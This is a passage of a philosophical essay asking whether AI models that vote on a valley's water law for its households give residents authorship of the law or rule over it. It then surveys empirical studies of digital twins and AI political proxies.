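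Ana can no longer make one of the complaints she had in the smaller valley, where the law could not pass without her vote. Here it would have passed by 611 to 389 even if she had voted no, and no other household could have changed the outcome alone. The officials can fairly ask what they have taken from anyone.

### What does one vote in a thousand control?

Ana can exercise autonomy in choosing a husband because the choice is up to her, but she only has a say in what a thousand households decide. Some philosophers conclude that voting is not a form of autonomy. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, rejects justifying democracy on the grounds that it gives people what they want or realizes a kind of self-government. Daniel Viehoff also denies that self-government explains why democracy is valuable in itself.

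Kolodny thinks democracy protects people from being one another's inferiors. As Pettit (2026) explains the view in *Domination and Subordination*, everyone has a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. One person stands beneath another when the other has power over her, or simply has more power or standing, and the difference shows in how they behave or feel. Kolodny suggests that our distaste for being inferior goes back to the pecking orders of other social animals. On his view, only individual human beings can stand in this relation, so nobody can be the inferior of a collective body.

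In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff compares democracy with friendship. Inequalities of power spoil a friendship, and he thinks equal political power is part of a similar, valuable relationship between citizens. He suggests that if a law's democratic origin can oblige people to obey it, democratic states may have authority where other states have none.

Neither view gives Ana much to complain about, since every household has one model with one vote and no neighbour ranks above her. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman similarly doubts that the argument from social equality can rule out a machine that rules by its own judgement, because such a machine would not live among us or collect the privileges that human rulers do. Kolodny and Viehoff could object that an official who can adjust the models has a power Ana lacks, but a system that nobody could tamper with would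 meet this objection.

### The legislative algorithm

Lovett and Zuehl argue in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that equality does not fully explain the value of democracy. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in facts about current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They accept that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but think it would lose an important democratic value by doing so.

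Inequality can't explain this loss, because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm. Coercion may not explain it either, if only agents can coerce people. Lovett and Zuehl compare the algorithm to an old constitution that the living cannot easily change. Kolodny holds that anything wrong with rule by the dead must be its bad results, but the algorithm has excellent results by definition. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that governing ourselves is good in its own right. This would also explain why a citizen who never takes part in politics misses something, and why it would not help if everyone were equally ignorant about politics.

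They use Viehoff's comparison to make a similar point. In a society whose customs always forbade sarcasm between friends, two friends could be perfectly equal, but their friendship would be worse because they could not shape it to suit themselves. Laws largely settle what citizens expect of each other, so equal citizens would also lose something if they had no part in making the laws.

The thought experiment relies on an intuition that not everyone shares. Someone who is uneasy about the algorithm may just doubt that the deity is reliable. Lechterman adds that many people might give up their part in politics in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

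Another difference is that the algorithm ignores what citizens want, whereas the thousand models are accurate only because they reflect what the residents want. So even if citizens under the algorithm have lost their influence over the law, the residents of the valley may not have lost theirs.

### How can many people be authors of one law?

Lovett and Zuehl start from Raz's idea of being the author of one's life. They add that a person is the author of something only if it expresses her intentions, which means her intentions must help cause it, not merely match it.

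Lovett and Zuehl argue that something can help cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Each of the 612 yes votes contributes to the majority, so each is a partial cause of the law, even though the limit would pass without any one of them.

This does not give any voter control. To meet that objection, they distinguish sole authorship from joint authorship. If Ana picks a colour and paints her house, she is the sole author of its colour. If she and a housemate decide together to paint it blue and then do so, they are its joint authors, even if neither would have wanted to paint it alone. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they say that people have a joint intention to do something when they meet three conditions:

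- **Shared aim:** each of them aims at their doing it together.
- **Compatible plans:** each plans to contribute, and the plans fit together. Ana might plan to paint the front and back while her housemate paints the sides.
- **Mutual responsiveness:** most of them are disposed to do their part just in case they think that enough of the others will do theirs. If Ana learns that nobody will paint the sides, she will leave the front alone too.

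When these attitudes bring something about in the normal way, the people who share them are its joint authors.

The political writer Benjamin Constant thought that an individual's influence is lost in the crowd of a large modern state. Lovett and Zuehl answer that we should measure the influence of the joint intention, which may be strong because so many people share it. They still require each author to have some influence, however small.

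Lovett and Zuehl think Ana would still lose something if the whole valley voted on whom she should marry. She might be outvoted, and even if she won, she would have had no authorship of the choice had she voted differently. Sole authorship is more secure, so people have good reason to want it in their private lives. But when a law binds a thousand households, they can't each be its sole author.

### Do the residents have a joint intention?

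Lovett and Zuehl illustrate their account with Social Security in the United States. By 1932, many Democratic voters may have aimed to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and been ready to do so if enough others would. If this led to his victory and then to the law, they were its joint authors. The 612 households could be in a similar position if they had campaigned for a limit for years, because they would then have shared an aim before anyone ran the models.

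If nobody had heard of the proposal, the residents would have at most a broader aim, such as keeping the source from drying up. Lovett and Zuehl say that people in Britain who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can still be joint authors of its existence. Similarly, the residents might still be authors of there being some protection for the valley's water, but not of the figure of 400 litres.

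The second condition is harder to meet, because when officials run the models in secret, the residents have no plans to contribute. An accurate model may show what Ana would have planned, but she has not planned it. If all the households had agreed to let models vote, they would have compatible plans to keep their models up to date and accept the count. Those plans would cover how laws are made, but they would not include a plan to limit water.

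Each model's vote could also depend on the others. Suppose Ana would support the limit only if she expected most of her neighbours to do so. Her model would have the same condition, and the thousand models could exchange forecasts until their answers stopped changing. In one respect this condition is Ana's own, since her model has it only because she does. But it depends on what she expects her neighbours to do, and she has no expectations about that because she doesn't know there is a vote.

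Lovett and Zuehl's examples of joint authorship include a jazz quartet in which the clarinettist changes tempo when the drummer does. Suppose four programs, each an accurate model of one player, record a piece while the players are asleep. The recording may sound just like the quartet, but the players have not listened to each other. Revel and Pénigaud similarly argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that combining people's opinions with software does not make those people a group. By contrast, the members of a citizens' assembly, who spend weekends working together, can claim authorship of their proposals and take responsibility for them.

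Many ordinary elections could also fail these conditions. If the residents had cast their own votes, but each out of habit and with no thought of acting together, they would not have been joint authors of the limit either. Having models vote for them would then have removed a chance at joint authorship that they were not going to use.

### Is a model a normal path from a will to a law?

Suppose the 612 do have a joint intention to limit water, and the officials built the models from what those residents said and did. The residents' intentions then helped to cause the law. Lovett and Zuehl reject lottocracy, in which a legislature chosen by lot makes the laws, because most citizens' intentions would not affect what it does. They think it makes no difference that other citizens would have supported the same laws if they had been in the chamber. The models' connection to the residents is more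 than hypothetical, because the residents' actual words and votes shaped the models' answers.

But an intention can cause the intended result in the wrong way. Suppose Ana intends to wake her neighbour by ringing his bell, and is so absorbed in this plan that she trips over a bucket. The noise wakes him. Her intention helped cause this, but she did not carry it out. Philosophers call such a causal path deviant. Lovett and Zuehl admit that deviance is hard to define, but suggest that if a third party constantly arranges the world so that your joint intentions are fulfilled, you may not be expressing them yourself.

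The officials look very much like this third party. They might reply that the match is no accident, because they keep the model up to date and its answer will change whenever Ana changes her mind. But a helpful third party could also keep track of her intentions. What seems to matter is whether Ana is doing something to get the law passed. Her footprints may lead a search party to her, but leaving them is a call for help only if she left them for that purpose. Similarly, when she complained to a neighbour about a dry well, she was not trying to make a law, even though a program later used the complaint to predict her vote.

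The path looks more normal if the residents set up the models themselves in order to get their views into law. The causal chain can be long, since Lovett and Zuehl accept that citizens can be authors of laws by electing representatives who share their views or removing those who don't. They also discuss a community that could easily remove its elders but leaves policy to them. Its members are authors of the elders' rule, but not of what the elders decide. Models that follow the residents' existing intentions would give the residents more authorship than these elders do. But on questions the residents have never considered, there would be no intentions for the models to follow.

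The requirement that each author have some influence causes another problem. If a statistical model could predict Ana's vote just as well after the officials had deleted every record of her, nothing she said or did contributed to the prediction. The officials might even find that they could predict the whole result from models of fifty households. The other 950 households would then have no influence on the law, even though the law would be the same. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews a single "voter of the year" and decides who should run the country.

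Lovett and Zuehl also require that a group be able to act differently than it does. The private soldiers who helped liberate France probably shared their generals' aim, but they couldn't have organized an invasion of Belgium instead. If officials choose the proposals and the models vote on them immediately, residents who would prefer a storage tank have no chance to organize support for one.

### What do the 388 lose?

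The outvoted households would not have been joint authors of the limit even if everyone had voted in person. Lovett and Zuehl accept this result and think that deep disagreement reduces the autonomy a democracy can offer. They add that losers may still be authors of older laws, of the general character of a policy, or of the fact that the community decides by voting. Here, officials chose the method of decision, so the 388 are not authors of that either.

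Another defence of democratic autonomy also covers people who lose the vote. Wilson (2021), in *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy*, argues that people have a claim to authority over the social context in which they choose, as well as a claim to act without interference. When people constantly shape one another's choices through common institutions, each has a claim to authority over the terms. A correct prediction would not satisfy this claim, because the terms could suit Ana without her having any authority over them. On this view, officials wrong all thousand households alike if they leave the residents out of the decision.

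The 388 also lose the chance to change their neighbours' minds. If they had persuaded 112 of the 612 to vote no, the result would have been a tie, and the limit would have failed.

### Can models argue on the residents' behalf?

For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, this chance is central to self-rule. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he holds that people subject to the law must also be able to see themselves as its authors, and that they become its authors through public argument. Revel and Pénigaud describe his two-track account of how this works. People raise problems and find reasons in cafés, associations, protests and newspapers, without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and other official bodies then turn public opinion into binding decisions, which they must justify to citizens and which citizens can challenge.

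Habermas also says that valid norms are those that everyone affected could agree to in rational discussion. He wants people to actually have that discussion, so it would not be enough for a simulation to work out what they would agree to. Revel and Pénigaud explain that he cares about how people's attitudes change when they give each other reasons. They conclude that "a mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation."

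The valley's result is ambiguous for this reason. The residents would have voted 612 to 388 on the day of the count, but they might have voted differently after three evenings of discussion. Perhaps a farmer at the bottom of the valley would have explained that the limit would ruin her, and 130 households would have changed their minds. Even perfectly accurate models of the residents' present views would not reflect this.

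The officials could let the models argue first. Lechterman reports that the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed something like this. Every citizen would have a personal bot, trained on her own answers and data, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Lechterman objects that the proposal neglects deliberation, since many theorists of democracy think that people can only fully develop their preferences by exchanging reasons in public. The bots could also merely bargain, with one household's bot trading a vote on water for a vote on roads. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit describes the alternative as a committee whose members must offer considerations relevant from everyone's point of view.

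Suppose the bots do exchange such reasons, and a perfectly accurate simulation of three evenings of discussion ends with 482 votes for the limit and 518 against. If the officials drop the limit, they follow opinions that the residents don't hold. The 612 households that wanted a limit still want one. They haven't heard the farmer, and they learn only that a discussion they never had would have changed the minds of 130 of them. If the officials adopt the limit, they ignore the arguments. Neither decision deals well with the households that would have changed their minds, because people have to hear the reasons themselves to do so.

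Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, have a milder version of this problem. A random sample of citizens discusses an issue in person, and the final poll indicates what the public would think after a similar discussion. Revel and Pénigaud note that we cannot attribute the result to the whole population, because most people took no part. But they can still learn from the arguments. If the officials published the bots' debate, the farmer's case might persuade some of her neighbours, and the bots would contribute to the discussion Habermas wanted without replacing it.

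### Who controls the models?

Pettit agrees that laws can be consistent with freedom if people have the right kind of power over them, but he does not require joint authorship. For him, a state dominates people if it can interfere in their lives at will, even if it never does. He quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who said that even a man with the gentlest master is a slave. To avoid domination, citizens must share control of the state equally. They must all have equal access to influence over it, and that influence must force the state to act on terms everyone can accept.

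Pettit offers a test of whether this control is strong enough. Suppose a planning decision lowers the value of your house. If you can see the loss as bad luck, like a natural accident, and have no reason to resent it as an act of someone else's will, the state does not dominate you. A committee that always made acceptable decisions would still fail the test if nobody could force it to make them. So would officials who always followed the models but were free to ignore them.

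Pettit considers a state where no official has any discretion because a robot runs it. The robot has no will and does all that its citizens might wish. He dismisses the idea because even an ideal robot could not keep up with changes in technology and in people's sense of their own interests. He adds that someone would still have to decide whether to introduce it, and that later generations must be able to decide whether to keep it, or they would be subject to the will of the people who set it up.

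The accuracy of the thousand models addresses the difficulty of keeping up, but not the question of who can remove them. If the residents had introduced the models by an ordinary vote and could inspect, challenge and switch them off, Pettit might have few remaining objections. A household that voted no through its model could then perhaps accept the limit as bad luck. Lovett and Zuehl would still think that residents who had formed no intention about the limit had not authored it.

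Pettit's view also differs from Kolodny's when the officials keep the models secret. For Pettit, a person can be dominated without knowing it. Kolodny's kind of inferiority has to show in how people treat or regard each other, so it is harder to find in a valley where everyone believes a normal election took place.

### Why not replace voting with a better instrument?

Accurate models could record far more of what people want than votes do, but Revel and Pénigaud give several reasons not to replace voting with a sophisticated system. Their paper is mainly about language models that summarise people's written opinions, so some of its arguments do not apply to the valley.

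One reason is that there may be no single answer for the instrument to find. Their example with three candidates can be adapted to a choice between the limit, a storage tank and no action. Of every seven households, four rank the limit first, the tank second and no action last. Two rank the tank first, no action second and the limit last. One ranks no action first, the tank second and the limit last. The limit has the most first places, but if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the tank beats it by nine points to eight. Even with perfect models of every household, we could not tell which option the valley wants until somebody chose a rule for counting. A yes-or-no vote on the limit avoids this problem only because somebody has already chosen the question.

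They also argue that voters can see how an election treats them as equals, since everyone knows that each person has one vote. A language model weighs people's statements in ways that are hard to interpret, so people cannot give informed consent to its results. The officials could partly answer this objection by publishing a list of the thousand votes, so that each household could check its own.

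Revel and Pénigaud add that a language model has no moral responsibility and cannot answer for its choices as a judge or an elected politician can. In the valley, the officials could answer for having run the models, but not for the view that 400 litres is a reasonable limit. Finally, Revel and Pénigaud worry that people would defer blindly to a system they believed to be wiser than themselves. This matters less for models that are only said to match the residents.

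Even an accurate match can be dangerous, though. Revel and Pénigaud, like Berlin, worry about rulers who silence opponents in the name of a will the opponents supposedly share, so they want to keep a gap between the people and every representation of them. They compare a good representation to a compass, which helps people find their way without fixing their route.

The officials could follow this advice by publishing 612 to 388 as a forecast and then holding the vote. Some of the 388 might read it and stay home. Others might try to win over the 112 households they need, so publishing the forecast could make it wrong.

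## What do existing digital representatives decide, and what is left to the person?

The thousand models match the residents only because the example assumes they do. Researchers have begun to build real models of individuals, mostly from large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. They often call a model of one person a digital twin. A digital representative is a model that speaks, bargains or votes as that person would. Very few of these systems have made binding decisions, but there is some evidence about how closely they match people and what people do when the match is poor.

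### A twin for every voter

César Hidalgo proposed that citizens' bots should negotiate laws with one another, an idea he calls augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea to 2018 and places it between electing representatives and voting on everything oneself.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested part of the idea with data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the people, then used them to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age,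 education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The model had not seen any choices made by the people it was predicting, so it estimated what someone of their age, education and politics would prefer. FORECAST allows for a program like this, which predicts Ana's choices from the records of people like her.

The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule does not apply, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. However, they predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Some models' answers also depended on the order of the two options,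 and were consistent less than 70% of the time.

An accuracy of 77% is too low for the water law. Suppose all seven households want the limit and each has a model that is right 77% of the time. If the models make their mistakes independently, all seven will vote yes only about 16% of the time.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. That would help officials who want a cheap opinion poll, but it gives no say to the people whose choices the model predicts.

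Gudiño and colleagues envisage a system in which each agent would be "controlled by its own human" and might vote on that person's behalf. They conclude that language models are not ready for this. Gudiño-Rosero also argues that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend her participation.

### How do researchers measure likeness?

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents to simulate more than 1,000 people, using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

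The agents matched people's answers less than 85% of the time, because that figure is adjusted for inconsistency. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so Park's team divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. If Ana repeats 80% of her answers and her agent matches 68%, the agent scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. An agent that matched 80% would score 100% and still get a fifth of her answers wrong. Her inconsistency also suggests that on some questions there may be no definite answer for a model to match.

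A second project, Twin-2K-500, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from over 500 survey answers each. The twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% after the same adjustment. Peng and colleagues then gave people from that project and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and her twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

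They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
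| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of personal answers were not more accurate, to a statistically significant degree, than twins given 14 basic facts. The personal answers improved the correlation, but it was still weak.

A model can be fairly accurate without knowing anything about a person if most people give similar answers. In the valley, where 612 of the 1,000 households would vote yes, a program that always printed "yes" would be right 61% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many models stayed close to what is typical of people in general, so low average error was not evidence that a model had captured the individual. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

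Peng and colleagues also found that twins relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they modelled. So a model meant to vote as Ana would may vote like a more rational version of her, which raises some of the problems of IMPROVED even though nobody chose to improve her. These tests used one set of volunteers and 2025 methods, and later twins may do better.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied mathematically what happens when a model fills gaps in its knowledge with what is typical. If a person wants θ and the typical person wants μ, her representative on average asks for

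λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more about herself. Suppose Ana wants a limit of 500 litres, the typical resident wants 400, and λ is 0.5. Her representative asks for 450. If one neighbour wants 300, his representative asks for 350, and the average is 400, just as it would have been in person. But if he also wants 500, the average is 450 and both lose out.

Revealing more about what they want takes people effort, so those who want similar things tend to rely on each other to do it, while those who disagree reveal more. Overall, a decision made through representatives is never closer to what the members want than if they had taken part themselves, although it can be closer for one of them.

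### Speaking for someone in a discussion

A representative may have to argue as well as vote. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, people wrote opinions on a political question. A program drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised it, and the program revised it. The researchers trained models to write only the criticism, based on the person's opinion and the draft, and tested them on people whose discussions were not in the training data.

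One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's response in that person's name only agreed with the draft, while the larger model's response also included the warning.

Jarrett's team argue that a representative does not need to use the person's words, as long as the discussion ends equally well for the participants. They define how far a representative falls short as the largest difference in expected score between using the real person and using the model, across a set of decision procedures and ways of scoring the result. In the experiment, they used one procedure and a program that estimated how far each participant would agree with the final statement. The estimates fell little or not at all when trained models replaced one person's criticism or everybody's, but fell considerably with untrained models.

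The drafting program tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which weakens this test. If it ignores what Ana writes, any substitute for her will produce the same statement. Equal outcomes may therefore show only that she had no influence. The researchers also did not ask the participants whether the models represented them, though they accept that human endorsement is the strongest test. They intended the models for trying out decision procedures, not for replacing human accountability.

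Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked the people represented how satisfied they were. They had 746 Americans help divide a budget among four AI-safety priorities in three ways, each on a randomly chosen topic. Participants debated with four AI agents themselves, gave a short interview to an agent that debated for them, or gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants debated themselves, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single AI. On a separate questionnaire, the agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and debating themselves. It closed 82% of the gap in fairness, and the remaining gap in fairness was not statistically significant.

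Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. Enoch's distinction may help explain this, since someone can feel that her views were represented and still miss having the last word. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". But speaking for themselves meant debating machines, and participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people.

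Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they debated and 13.9 when their agents debated for them. Delegating the debate may therefore lose some of the rethinking that Habermas wanted from public argument, although the interview and the result still changed people's minds.

The same researchers ran 5,947 debates between agents that represented simulated people. They measured each person's influence as

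100 − ½ Σ |*p* − *g*|,

where *p* is the percentage she wanted for a priority, *g* is the percentage the group gave it, and Σ adds up the differences over all four. If she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the result is 80. Agents had more influence when they had instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred figures. They also gained by speaking later, and their influence depended on which company's model they ran on. If the valley's models debated before voting, residents with equally accurate models could have unequal power, even if every model had one vote at the end.

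### Who corrects the agent?

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents discuss political and social questions for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks for open discussions at intervals she has chosen and joins those where it rates its notes as good enough to represent her. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the statements that agents have proposed and may propose one itself. A voting rule that compares statements in pairs then picks the group's statement. The user may not know the discussion is taking place.

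When Low's team wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, but did not directly measure how well the agents matched their users. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity was 0.745 when agents worked from their notes alone and 0.649 when they had interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions followed such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and the team suspect that the language models' own tendencies were affecting the opinions.

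Users can edit the notes, opinions and rankings, have the agent rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that another program rated most likely to misrepresent her. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been content, or they may never have looked. People can't ratify an act they don't know about, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence of approval.

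The few corrections users made show problems with the opinions the agents wrote. Some users softened claims, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting" in a description of AI as infrastructure. The agents' instructions forbade hedging, which may be one reason the claims were too strong. One user rejected a passage as too hard to understand. Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, but the rewritten opinion included this concession and still supported world government, so the user gave up.

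Correcting the notes changes what an agent does in future but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The site also cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. A correction therefore doesn't prove that the agent was inaccurate, because it may have been right about what she thought last month.

### Ask first, or only when unsure?

*Voting (future)*, a proposal in a public consultation in Geneva (participer.ge.ch), describes an AI twin that votes exactly as the citizen would. Before voting, the twin would send her a message explaining how it will vote and why. She could change the criteria, correct the decision, check that the twin had made the choice she wanted, or "unplug" it and vote herself. The canton or the federal government would develop the AI.

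The twin would presumably vote even if Ana ignored the messages, and few Habermolt users corrected their agents. The state would also be running models of its citizens' politics.

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a proxy that would learn a voter's views from her voting record and her conversations with it. It would not need to consult her when these made her position clear, and it would ask her when they did not. It could also check its guesses with her and learn how often she wanted it to do so. Schneier and Sanders think such proxies could let people vote on hundreds of detailed questions and give a more equal say to groups who seldom vote.

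But the software would then decide when to ask Ana. Habermolt's agents also join discussions when they rate their notes as sufficient, and the opinions they gave in those cases were the most alike. A proxy could mistake a typical view for hers and never check with her. Schneier and Sanders worry about mistakes, hacking and bias towards the company that built the proxy. They add that people form their political views by discussing them, and might lose their convictions if they came to accept a machine's account of what they think.

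In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) wants every citizen to have an agent that votes on every bill. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a hired lawyer with specialist knowledge, not a clone, so it might vote differently from its owner because it understood the bill better. The paper reports no experiment and assumes that researchers will first solve problems such as bias and error. Lavi worries most that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it.

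Giving people more control over an agent may not make them check it more. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, a 2026 study of agents for household energy decisions, has participants help develop a written description of their preferences, and they receive a copy that they can edit or delete at any time. The researcher then compares the agent's survey answers with theirs and has the agent trade solar power in a computer model. According to the subtitle, "participation may drive overtrust". If so, people who helped build an agent may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

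The table shows which version of Ana's model each system most resembles. None of the systems is a COPY, because a language model that imitates a person's answers does not duplicate her mind.

| System | Closest version | What it decides | The person's say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gudiño and colleagues' test | FORECAST | Nothing; it predicts choices between proposals | None over the predictions; in the system they envisage, she controls her agent |
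| Survey twins, as in Peng and colleagues | FORECAST | Nothing; they answer research questions | She supplies the data and answers the questions separately |
| Jarrett and colleagues' models | FORECAST | One written criticism, in a rerun of a past discussion | She wrote her own in the original discussion |
| Anthis and colleagues' agents | MANDATE | What to argue about a budget | An interview beforehand, but no part in the debate |
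| Habermolt | MANDATE | Which discussions to join, and what to write and support | She can see, edit or withdraw its work, usually afterwards |
| Energy agents | MANDATE | Survey answers and simulated trades | She can edit or delete its description and leave the study |
| Geneva proposal | MANDATE | Her vote | Notice and reasons beforehand; she can correct it or vote herself |
| Schneier and Sanders's proxy | MANDATE | Her vote, when her view seems clear | It asks when unsure, and as often as she wants |
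| Lavi's bot | MANDATE, with some of IMPROVED | Her vote on every bill | She sets its freedom and can step in |
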